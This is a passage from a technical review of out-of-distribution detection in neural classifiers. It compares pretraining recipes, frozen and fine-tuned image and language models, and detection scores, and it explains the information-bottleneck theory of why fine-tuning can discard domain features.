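| DINO (self-supervised), then a trained final layer | 75.3% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of an image) | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
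| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

Across all 56 networks, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.04 with AUROC and −0.04 with FPR95, where 0 means no consistent relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. But up to the accuracy of the original recipe, more accurate networks tended to detect outliers better, with a correlation of 0.38 for AUROC. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing between good classifiers, although a very inaccurate classifier is usually also a poor detector.

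The seven networks with self-supervised or contrastive training all had a lower average AUROC than the original recipe. Self-supervision on ImageNet alone evidently does not give the benefit seen with broad pretraining, so that benefit more likely comes from the breadth of the data.

The interaction between network and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the score alone. Krumpl and colleagues also found that mixup, CutMix and the newer torchvision recipe made representations narrower and sparser, with more activations near zero. These changes in geometry do not by themselves show how much information about the input was lost.

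### Geometry and the choice of score

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the shape of a representation could predict which scores would work on it. They compared VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, with a pretrained and fine-tuned Vision Transformer. They used three training methods for VGG-13 and trained each combination of network and method five times. They tested 22 scores on four in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet). The outliers came from six standard sets, including house numbers, textures and scenes.

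For VGG-13, energy and max-logit were the strongest scores on outliers close to the training classes. Scores that use distances or angles in the representation became more competitive as the outliers got farther from those classes. For the Vision Transformer, the leading scores measured the error in reconstructing an input's representation from the main directions of the in-distribution data.

The two networks also differed in neural collapse, the tendency late in training for all examples of a class to map to nearly the same point. One measure is the mismatch between each class's average representation and the final layer's weights for that class, with a smaller mismatch indicating more collapse. The mismatch was 0.03–0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85–1.27 for the pretrained Vision Transformer, which was therefore much less collapsed. Across configurations, similar detection scores tended to work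 best for models with similar collapse measurements, with correlations of 0.37–0.70.

These measurements were enough to recommend scores for a third network, ResNet-18, without any outlier data. Choosing from the recommended shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between always using the best single score and making the ideal choice. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the recommendations did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. The main comparison also doesn't show that pretraining caused the weaker collapse, because VGG-13 and the Vision Transformer also differ in architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say the association between collapse and scores may not be causal.

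### Outliers from the pretraining data

The surveys do not rule out another explanation for the pretraining benefit. A network pretrained on millions of web images may already have learned about the supposed outliers. It would then detect them by recognising them, and the benefit could disappear with outliers that are new to the network.

However, having seen the outliers during pretraining does not necessarily make them easier to detect. A network that has learned to recognise dragonflies may represent them well away from the cats and trucks of the target task, but the task's final layer divides the whole representation space among the task's classes. If dragonfly images are spread widely through that space, some will fall deep inside the region for "cat" or "truck" and get a confident label.

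Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested this directly. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, kept the representation fixed and trained a new final layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) or Food-101 (photographs of dishes). For familiar outliers, they used held-out images from the ImageNet classes the networks had trained on, after removing any classes that overlapped with the target task.

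They compared supervised pretraining, which uses ImageNet's labels, with several self-supervised methods. The next table shows AUROC for ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the task and MSP as the score. The iNaturalist images show plants and the SUN images show scenes. Both sets have a similar resolution to the ImageNet outliers but contain none of ImageNet-1k's classes.

| Pretraining | ImageNet outliers, fixed representation | iNaturalist outliers, fixed representation | SUN outliers, fixed representation | ImageNet outliers, full fine-tuning |
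|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 97.1% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

With supervised pretraining, the network detected outliers from familiar classes 6–8 points better than the other photographs. With SwAV and MoCo v2, it detected them 4–9 points worse, and the result with BYOL was mixed. These gaps are rough estimates, since plants and scenes differ from ImageNet's objects in more than familiarity. But the outliers' inherent difficulty cannot explain the whole pattern, because the same outliers were easier to detect than the other photographs with supervised pretraining and harder with SwAV and MoCo v2.

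BYOL and SwAV detected outliers less well than the supervised network, even though both were more accurate on CIFAR-10. The gap in detection was even larger for Vision Transformers. With CIFAR-100 as the task, AUROC on the ImageNet outliers was 89.5% after supervised pretraining and 56.6% after DINO, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method arranges the classes. Supervised pretraining pulls images of one class together, so an entire class of outliers tends to stay outside the regions of the task's classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't pull them together in this way, so the images scatter. Their diagram of the decision boundaries illustrates this explanation but doesn't show measured positions of the outliers.

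CLIP did worse than the supervised network in the same test. With CIFAR-10 as the task, a ResNet-50 from CLIP had an AUROC of 61.1% on the ImageNet outliers, compared with 95.8% for the supervised network. With Caltech-101 as the task and a second set of ImageNet outliers, the figures were 86.4% and 97.5%. Miyai and colleagues assumed that CLIP's 400 million web images made most natural photographs familiar to it, but they did not search its training data for the outliers. CLIP was also trained with a different method and a different amount of data, so the result cannot show whether familiarity caused the gap.

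The weak results were largely due to the score. When Miyai and colleagues discarded the final layer and used nearest-neighbour distance, AUROC on the ImageNet outliers rose from 69.4% to 100.0% for MoCo v2 and from 61.1% to 98.9% for CLIP. Part of this success is probably due to image quality, because the CIFAR images are enlarged from 32×32 pixels and therefore blurry, whereas the ImageNet outliers are sharp. When the outliers were CIFAR-100 images, which are equally blurry, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 77–84%. On Caltech-101, where resolution is less of a clue, it still raised MoCo v2's AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4%.

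Full fine-tuning nearly removed the disadvantage of self-supervised pretraining, as the last column of the table shows. For MoCo v2, AUROC rose by almost 24 points. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. They argue that changing all the weights erases what the network had learned about the outliers, so the outliers no longer scatter into the task's classes. Another possibility is that fine-tuning groups the CIFAR-10 images more tightly and makes the classifier's confidence more informative. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it reports only MSP after fine-tuning. In either case, the frozen representation already held enough information to identify the outliers, and fine-tuning made the confidence score reflect it.

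### Overlap between pretraining data and benchmarks

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 54 models from nine architecture families with six pretraining set-ups. With MSP as the score, detection generally improved with accuracy up to about 75%, above which models of similar accuracy varied more in detection. On one outlier set, ImageNet-OOD, the best Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt networks showed a jump in AUROC with almost no change in accuracy. Those models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. Li and colleagues conclude that exposure to similar images produced the strong result. But the comparison includes no models pretrained on ImageNet-21k without the outlier classes, so broader pretraining might have produced some of the jump even without overlap.

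*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, first estimates how much its outlier images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. It reports with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models have an overlap of no more than 5%. "Out of distribution" here means unlike the model's own training data, not unlike a downstream task. A low overlap rules out one source of inflated results, but the estimate does not measure how much a given amount of overlap would change detection.

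Bitterwolf and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on that question. They compared NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k with those that do not, and noticed no substantial difference in how much ImageNet-21k pretraining helped. If the benefit came mainly from recognising the outliers, the overlapping classes should have gained much more.

Individual classes also show that pretraining can teach a network to recognise an outlier without making a detector for a different task reject it. The best detector in their study, a Vision Transformer with ImageNet-21k pretraining and the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals. It often confused them with sea lions, which are an ImageNet-1k class. But "fur seal" is a class in ImageNet-21k, and a Vision Transformer that classifies images into the ImageNet-21k classes labelled 92% of the fur seal images correctly.

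### How much of the benefit could overlap explain?

Miyai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test suggests that, with supervised pretraining, familiar classes can add roughly 6–8 points to AUROC. That would be a substantial gain compared with the 11 points by which Fort and colleagues' model beat the previous best method on CIFAR-10 outliers. It is unclear whether the estimate applies to that result. The everyday classes of CIFAR-10 may well occur in ImageNet-21k, but Miyai and colleagues treat CIFAR images as unfamiliar to ImageNet networks because of their low resolution.

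Overlap between the pretraining data and the outliers cannot explain the gains on synthetic images. In Müller and Hein's survey, ImageNet-21k pretraining produced the strongest detectors on the synthetic unit tests as well as on NINCO, but ImageNet-21k is a collection of labelled photographs and is unlikely to contain many plain grey squares or images of random noise. Overlap also does not explain why self-supervised networks detect outliers well, since familiar classes usually made these networks' confidence scores less reliable.

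Removing the outlier classes from pretraining would be the decisive test of how much overlap matters, but Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika did not do this for CIFAR detection. Using outliers that are rare in general photograph collections, such as chest X-rays given to a colon classifier, also limits the effect of overlap. On present evidence, overlap probably accounts for several AUROC points on some benchmarks whose outliers come from the labelled pretraining classes, and for little of the gain on NINCO or on synthetic images.

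## Frozen models compared with fine-tuned ones

The most direct test of whether fine-tuning harms detection is to apply the same score to one pretrained network before and after fine-tuning. Both versions had the same pretraining, so overlap between the pretraining data and the outliers can't by itself explain a difference in the results.

Most studies comparing frozen and fine-tuned models use text. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of RoBERTa-base, a Transformer with about 125 million parameters, for ten epochs in three ways. Cross-entropy training, the standard method for classifiers, raises the probability of the correct class. Task-adaptive pretraining first trains the network for three more epochs to predict masked words in the task's own texts, then trains it as a classifier with cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive training adds an objective that pulls together the representations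 of texts from the same class and pushes different classes apart.

The main in-distribution dataset was 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts from online discussion groups on twenty topics. The outliers came from seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions, requests to a digital assistant, and RTE, a set of news and Wikipedia sentences for testing logical inference. With the frozen network and the Mahalanobis score, FPR95 was 0% on six of the seven datasets and 1.2% on the other. After fine-tuning by any of the three methods, FPR95 was between 9% and 35%.

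Uppaal and colleagues also tested two harder cases. In one, the training data were IMDB film reviews and the outliers were SST-2 film reviews. In the other, they split the categories of a single news source into two groups, trained on one and used the other as outliers. The table shows FPR95 for all three cases.

| Training data and outliers | Score | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
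|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | Mahalanobis | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| IMDB reviews, SST-2 reviews | Mahalanobis | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| News, unseen categories of the same source | Nearest neighbour | 84.5% | 48.9% | 51.3% | 46.5% |

The order reverses in the last row, where the outliers are unseen news categories. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was 81.6% with the frozen network and 92.5% after contrastive fine-tuning. With the Mahalanobis score, the frozen network reached only 55.0%, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning therefore made out-of-domain outliers harder to detect and in-domain outliers easier.

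The arrangement of the representations suggests why. In the frozen network, the average representations of the twenty newsgroup classes pointed in almost the same direction, about 1.5 degrees apart. The whole dataset formed one tight cluster, with texts from other datasets outside it. Fine-tuning for one epoch moved the class averages to about 90 degrees apart. Uppaal and colleagues argue that texts from other datasets then land between the class clusters, where distances are less informative. By contrast, the familiar and unseen news categories start out mixed together in one cluster, so fine-tuning helps a detector tell them apart by separating the classes.

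### Most of the change comes early

The next table shows how quickly detection changed during cross-entropy training, measured after each epoch with the same datasets and scores as before.

| Measure | Frozen | After 1 epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups | No trained classifier | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| FPR95, RTE outliers | 0.0% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Accuracy on IMDB | No trained classifier | 93.8% | 93.9% |
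| FPR95, SST-2 outliers | 0.4% | 25.4% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy on news categories | No trained classifier | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| FPR95, unseen news categories | 84.5% | 48.1% | 48.9% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending fine-tuning before the classifier reaches its best accuracy. This works well on IMDB, where nine further epochs added 0.1 points of accuracy and more than doubled the share of outliers accepted. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch lowers accuracy by almost 7 points, and most of the damage to detection has already happened by then. The improvement on unseen news categories also came in the first epoch, so it did not require long training.

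The decline over training affected the distance-based scores. The AUROC of MSP on RTE rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 83.3% after ten, but remained well below the Mahalanobis score's 94.5%. If MSP were the only score used, longer fine-tuning could appear to improve detection.

Linear probing preserves the frozen representation, but on 20 Newsgroups it reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Someone who needs both accurate labels and the frozen model's detection ability can use a fine-tuned network to classify texts and a frozen one to check whether they belong to the task.

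### Separating changes of source from new classes

The reversal could have been peculiar to one news dataset. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on eight benchmarks, again using RoBERTa-base. Four benchmarks have non-semantic shifts, where the outliers have the same labels as the training data but come from another source. Two of these pair IMDB with SST-2, one in each direction, and two pair Twitter posts with Jigsaw, another dataset for detecting toxic comments. The other four have semantic shifts, where the outliers are unseen classes from the same dataset. Two of these use news articles and two use requests to digital assistants.

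A classifier could often label the outliers with non-semantic shifts correctly, but Chen and colleagues count them as inputs to reject because accuracy tends to drop on them. This cautious policy suits applications where errors have serious consequences. The table gives the average FPR95 over each group of four benchmarks.

| Detector | Non-semantic shifts | Semantic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
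| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Nearest neighbour, frozen | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| MSP, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 56.9% |

With the Mahalanobis score, fine-tuning made detection worse on all four benchmarks where the outliers came from a different source and better on all four where they belonged to new classes. The frozen model's results varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. It accepted 0.01% of the outliers when the training data were SST-2 reviews and the outliers were IMDB reviews. In the toxicity tests, it accepted 44% when the training data came from Twitter and 74% when they came from Jigsaw. The fine-tuned model did worse, accepting 88% and 96%, but it isn't fair to call frozen models in general "near perfect".

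Text length probably accounts for some of the near-perfect results. Chen and colleagues point out that IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that posts in 20 Newsgroups are also much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. They scored texts by the raw probability that a Llama 2 language model assigns to them, which tends to be lower for longer texts. With newsgroup posts as the training data and SST-2 as outliers, AUROC was 0.8%. The ranking was almost perfectly backwards, so a detector that flagged short texts would probably have done very well.

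The difference between frozen and fine-tuned models is still meaningful. Length is a real property of the input, and if fine-tuning makes it harder to recover from the representation, that is an example of the loss under discussion. Chen and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on RoBERTa's representations at successive stages of fine-tuning on SST-2. One classifier estimated the length of a sentence, and the other detected whether two adjacent words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning continued, while accuracy on the sentiment task rose and detection of IMDB reviews got worse. These trends are consistent with the loss of general features causing the poorer detection, but they don't establish it.

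They then tried three ways to prevent the loss. They used an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting, set the learning rate ten times higher for the final layer than for the rest of the network, or trained the final layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network. On non-semantic shifts, these methods reduced FPR95 from 81.0% to 78.4%, 76.2% and 60.3% respectively. Training the final layer first worked best, but its FPR95 was still about twice the frozen model's 29.9%. It also made detection of new classes worse, raising FPR95 from 33.9% to 41.6%.

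### Using both models

Since the two representations are good at different things, Chen and colleagues combined them in a score called GNOME. It computes a Mahalanobis distance $d$ in the frozen model and another in the fine-tuned model. The two distances have different scales, so the method subtracts each one's mean $m$ on normal validation texts and divides by its standard deviation $s$ before averaging:

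$$S_{\mathrm{GNOME}}(x)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{frozen}}(x)-m_{\mathrm{frozen}}}{s_{\mathrm{frozen}}}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x)-m_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{s_{\mathrm{tuned}}}\right).$$

A text that is far from normal in either representation can therefore get a high score. GNOME's FPR95 was 36.9% on non-semantic shifts and 36.1% on semantic shifts. The better of the two single models did slightly better on each type of shift, but choosing between them requires knowing which kind of outlier to expect. Over all eight benchmarks, GNOME averaged 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models still averaged 55.4%, so using more networks does not by itself explain the improvement.

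Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also used a model from before and after fine-tuning, but compared the probabilities that each assigns to a text instead of its representations. They fine-tuned language models to predict the words of in-distribution texts, without class labels, and scored a new text by

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x)}.$$

Fine-tuning makes texts like those of the task more probable, so the ratio of their probability under the pretrained model to that under the fine-tuned model is low. Other texts gain less, or become less probable, and get a higher ratio. A text's length affects both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels out. When Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, the ratio detected texts from RTE with an FPR95 of 0.1%. It also worked well for detecting requests to digital assistants that belonged to classes missing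 from the training data, with AUROCs of 99.4%, 99.3% and 91.7% on three datasets.

The ratio uses the base model as a description of outliers, which works only if the outliers resemble ordinary language. On spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, the ratio had an AUROC of 86.6%, while the probability alone had 96.0%.

### Near-OOD detection without fine-tuning

Part of the frozen model's weakness on unseen classes comes from how the detector uses the representation. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues represented a text by the final activations for a special token at its beginning. When they instead averaged all the tokens' activations in the first and last layers, the frozen model's FPR95 on semantic shifts fell from 70.7% to 47.5%. The original RoBERTa is also fairly small and old, so it is unclear whether stronger models would need fine-tuning at all.

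*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) examines 59 pairings of a frozen network with a detection task, 51 for images and 8 for text. The networks include three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and three sizes of the language model Qwen3. Neither of the paper's two detectors uses class labels. The simpler one is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all the training data, rather than a separate mean for each class.

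The other detector, ReSCOPED, looks at the local shape of the data. It trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from representations. The direction in which the model moves a noisy representation $z$ gives an estimate of $s(z)$, the gradient of the log-density, which points towards regions where the data are more common. ReSCOPED compares the squared length of this gradient with a measure of curvature:

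$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla s(z))}.$$

For data from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, $T$ is close to 1 at a typical point. Real representations have other typical values of $T$, so the detector flags an input whose $T$ is rare among the training data.

The largest DINOv3 network tested, DINOv3-L, reached an AUROC of 94.3% with ReSCOPED when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 the outliers. This result used neither fine-tuning nor class labels, and it is close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues obtained with a fine-tuned Vision Transformer. The next table shows how the results changed with network size on three other near-OOD tests. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard is a set of images chosen to be semantically close to ImageNet's classes.

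| Frozen network | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis / ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard, Mahalanobis / ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200 vs NINCO, Mahalanobis / ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 86.4% / 86.4% | 71.4% / 61.7% | 70.0% / 61.2% |
| DINOv3, base | 92.3% / 91.9% | 79.5% / 82.9% | 80.0% / 83.8% |
| DINOv3, large | 97.0% / 96.9% | 86.5% / 85.5% | 90.8% / 91.0% |

The two detectors differ greatly in complexity, but with the largest network their results were almost the same. Barkley and colleagues infer that representation quality matters more than the choice of detector once the network is strong enough. For CIFAR, they reduced every image to 32×32 pixels before enlarging it, so that differences in sharpness could not reveal the outliers.

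*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) found that size had a similar effect in frozen LLaMA language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. The study split banking requests into familiar and unseen classes. The Mahalanobis AUROC stayed around 90% for the three smaller models and rose to 95.1% for the largest. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model raised its AUROC from 89.6% to 95.8%, about the same as the frozen model nine times its size.

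Near-OOD detection therefore does not seem to require fine-tuning in every case. Weaker networks require it because their representations mix familiar and unseen classes, but in a stronger network, pretraining may already have separated them.

The revised view is limited because Barkley and colleagues compared their frozen networks with published results for older fine-tuned ones and did not fine-tune DINOv3 themselves. Fine-tuning it might still improve near-OOD detection, as it did on NINCO for the ImageNet-21k models in Müller and Hein's survey.

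The image results also concern everyday objects, which large photo collections cover well. Pretraining on such collections may not separate two types of tissue that only a pathologist can tell apart. Even if it scored well on CIFAR, a frozen network would then have the same difficulty with an unseen tissue type that RoBERTa had with unseen news categories.

In text, labels still seem to help substantially on some near-OOD tests. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests in 150 classes, the best frozen Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 90.3%. A detector that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained with the class labels reached 98.2%, although the two studies may have divided the data differently. Larger models aren't always better. Chen and colleagues found that frozen RoBERTa-large accepted more outliers than RoBERTa-base on both semantic and non-semantic shifts. On non-semantic shifts, it accepted 58.7% of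 outliers, compared with 29.9% for RoBERTa-base.

### When fine-tuning helps or does no harm

Several results do not fit the rule that fine-tuning harms detection of out-of-domain outliers. In Müller and Hein's survey, most ImageNet-21k networks rejected the synthetic images more reliably after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. This may be partly because ImageNet's classes cover a wider range than the two labels of a sentiment task.

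The text results that Barkley and colleagues collected include another exception. With SST film reviews as the training data and texts from other sources as outliers, frozen BERT had an AUROC of 96.5%, and the best adapted version had 98.1%. The adaptation included training BERT to distinguish the reviews from an auxiliary dataset, whereas ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a network to tell domains apart.

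The training objective can also determine whether fine-tuning does harm. Liu, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to write out the name of the correct class, so the model kept predicting text, as it had in pretraining. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the Mahalanobis AUROC of the 7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning.

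| Training data | Outliers | Frozen | Fine-tuned to write the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 reviews | Other datasets | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Other datasets | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Banking requests | Unseen banking requests | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Travel requests | Unseen travel requests | 89.5% | 98.0% |

The improvement on unseen classes came with almost no loss on other datasets, where the frozen model had little room to improve. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues replaced the model's word-prediction layer with a classifier and trained the model on SST-2, the distance-based scores got worse, as they had for RoBERTa, so the model's size alone did not prevent this. Other datasets evidently stayed well separated from the task's classes when the model was trained to generate the label, but not when it was trained with a classifier.

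Little of this evidence uses language models from the past two years. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned models, but on accuracy under distribution shift rather than out-of-distribution detection. A linear probe on a frozen model achieved 76% of a fine-tuned detector's above-chance performance at recognising AI-written text from unfamiliar generators.

Image-text models are the last exception. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, adapted CLIP to several tasks using 16 images per class. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of short texts such as "a photo of a cat". Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with vectors that are adjusted during training. CoOp learns one set of vectors for the task, and CoCoOp also adjusts them to each image.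 A third method, TipAdaptor, requires no training and compares each image with the stored examples as well as with the texts.

Ming and Li scored images in two ways. Maximum similarity is the image's similarity to the closest class. Maximum concept matching (MCM) converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax and takes the largest, so it also depends on how much the closest class stands out from the others. A low value of either score indicates an outlier. The table shows average FPR95 with Caltech-101 as the task and photographs of scenes, textures, plants and animals as outliers.

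| Version of CLIP | Maximum similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.0% | 15.3% |
| TipAdaptor, without training | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| CoOp | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Adaptation helped with both scores, but switching unchanged CLIP to MCM reduced FPR95 by 23 points, while CoCoOp then reduced it by only 10 more. TipAdaptor got most of the improvement without any training, so much of the benefit apparently comes from having example images of the classes. The Mahalanobis score on CLIP's image representations alone did much worse, at 46.3%, partly because 16 images per class are too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably.

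All these methods leave CLIP's image and text encoders frozen. They change only what the detector compares an image's representation with, so adaptation cannot remove information about the input from that representation. The results show that adapting a model to a task can improve detection, but they are not evidence that CLIP would detect outliers equally well after full fine-tuning.

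## The information-bottleneck theory and what it predicts

Fine-tuning made RoBERTa worse at detecting texts from other sources and better at detecting unseen categories of news. One explanation for both changes comes from information-bottleneck theory, which says that a classifier learns to keep the information that separates its classes and discard the rest. What it keeps helps it notice a new class, but it discards anything that would reveal a text from another source. Getting from the theory to a prediction about outliers takes several steps, and one of them doesn't follow from the mathematics.

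### Keeping only what is relevant

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines what is relevant in a signal through another variable, which a summary of the signal should help to predict. For a speech recording, that variable could be the words or the speaker's identity. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, so it is a good summary for someone who wants the words but not for someone who wants to identify the speaker.

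For a classifier, let $X$ be the input, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the representation that the network computes from $X$. A good representation carries a lot of information about the label and little about the input. The information-bottleneck loss combines these aims, and lower values are better:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

Each bit $Z$ carries about the input adds 1 to the loss, and each bit it carries about the label subtracts $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0, the best representation maps every input to the same point. As $\beta$ grows, keeping more detail becomes worthwhile. Both amounts of information depend on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which Tishby and colleagues took as known and fixed.

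A representation $Z$ of an input $X$ is sufficient for the label $Y$ if it keeps all the information in the input about the label, so that $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$. A sufficient representation is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient representation, which means it contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose the input is a random whole number from 1 to 8 and the label is whether the number is even. The number itself is sufficient and takes 3 bits. Its remainder after division by 4 is also sufficient and takes 2 bits. The minimal sufficient representation is the answer "even" or "odd", which takes 1 bit.

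*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, explains that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient representation. The bottleneck loss relaxes the goal of finding one by allowing $Z$ to be partly random and to lose some information about the label.

### Tishby's theory of deep networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the principle to networks with many layers. Each layer $h_i$ computes its activations from those of the layer before it. By the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information about a variable that the network no longer has access to, so

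$$I(X;Y)\ge I(h_1;Y)\ge I(h_2;Y)\ge\cdots\ge I(h_m;Y).$$

The data-processing inequality implies that information lost in one layer cannot return in a later one, whether it concerns the label or the kind of input. If an early layer removes every difference between slides and X-rays, no detector that uses only the last layer can tell them apart.

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that each layer should keep what predicts the label and compress everything else. Their reason was accuracy on new examples, not detecting outliers. If a representation $Z$ takes $K$ distinct values, an estimate from $n$ training examples can overstate its true information about the label $Y$, $I(Z;Y)$, by an amount of order $K|\mathcal{Y}|/\sqrt{n}$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. Compression reduces $K$ and therefore the possible error. They presented full compression as an ideal and saw no reason to think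 the training algorithms of the time would reach it.

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) went further, proposing that ordinary training compresses representations even though the training objective doesn't require it. On this account, a network first fits the labels quickly, then spends most of training discarding information about the input. This compression hypothesis is Tishby's, though it is sometimes credited to the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, whose group tested it and disputed much of it. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) argued that a separate compression phase does not occur in general, but found that networks do compress the parts of an input that are irrelevant to the task.

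### The prediction for outliers

The colon classifier's training images are all tissue slides, so the features that mark an image as a slide do not help it tell tissue types apart. These are domain features, and the features that do help are class features. If training produces a minimal representation, it contains no domain features. The representation of a chest X-ray then depends only on its class features, such as some aspect of its texture, and may land among the representations of a familiar tissue type.

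The theory predicts that out-of-distribution detection depends heavily on the breadth of the training data. When a dataset contains animals, vehicles and buildings, features that identify the kind of object also help to predict the label, so the network should keep them. Classifiers trained on a narrow dataset should have more trouble with out-of-domain outliers, though they should still handle in-domain outliers better than a network that never learned the class features. Broad pretraining should supply domain features, and fine-tuning on a narrow task should remove them.

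The text experiments of Uppaal and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues fit this pattern. Müller and Hein's finding that fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes improved detection fits too, since that task is unusually broad. But these results would also fit other explanations in which fine-tuning damages general features, so they don't show that compression is the cause.

### The domain-feature-collapse theorem

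Yang and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse*. It rests on four assumptions:

- The input $x$ consists of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, which are statistically independent.
- The class features determine the label $y$, while the domain features determine the domain, which is the same for every training example.
- The representation $z$ is a deterministic function of the input and is sufficient for the label.
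- Among all such representations, $z$ has the lowest bottleneck loss.

The conclusion is that $I(x_d;z)=0$: the representation carries no information about the domain features.

The proof starts from the fact that $z$ is a function of $x$. Its information about the input therefore equals its own entropy, $I(x;z)=H(z)$. All sufficient representations carry the same information about the label, so they differ in loss only through $H(z)$, which splits into two parts:

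$$H(z)=I(z;x_y)+H(z\mid x_y).$$

The quantity $I(z;x_y)$ must be at least $H(y)$, because $z$ and the class features each determine the label. The quantity $H(z\mid x_y)$ measures how much $z$ varies once the class features are known, and only domain features can cause that variation. A copy of the label has $H(z)=H(y)$, the lowest possible value, so every optimal representation must have $H(z\mid x_y)=0$. Such a representation is a function of the class features alone. Since the class features are independent of the domain features, it carries no information about the domain features. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by sorting candidate representations according to whether they depend on class features, domain features or both.

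The theorem covers only representations that minimise the bottleneck loss, although Yang and colleagues describe the collapse as inevitable for supervised learning on a single domain. They acknowledge that real training may not fully compress representations, for example when a network has more parameters than it needs or is trained with little regularisation.

Independence is also a strong assumption. The textures that distinguish tissue types may take values in an X-ray that never occur in a slide. A detector could then flag the X-ray from these class features alone, and the theorem does not rule this out even when the representation has lost the domain features.

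### Fano's inequality and partial compression

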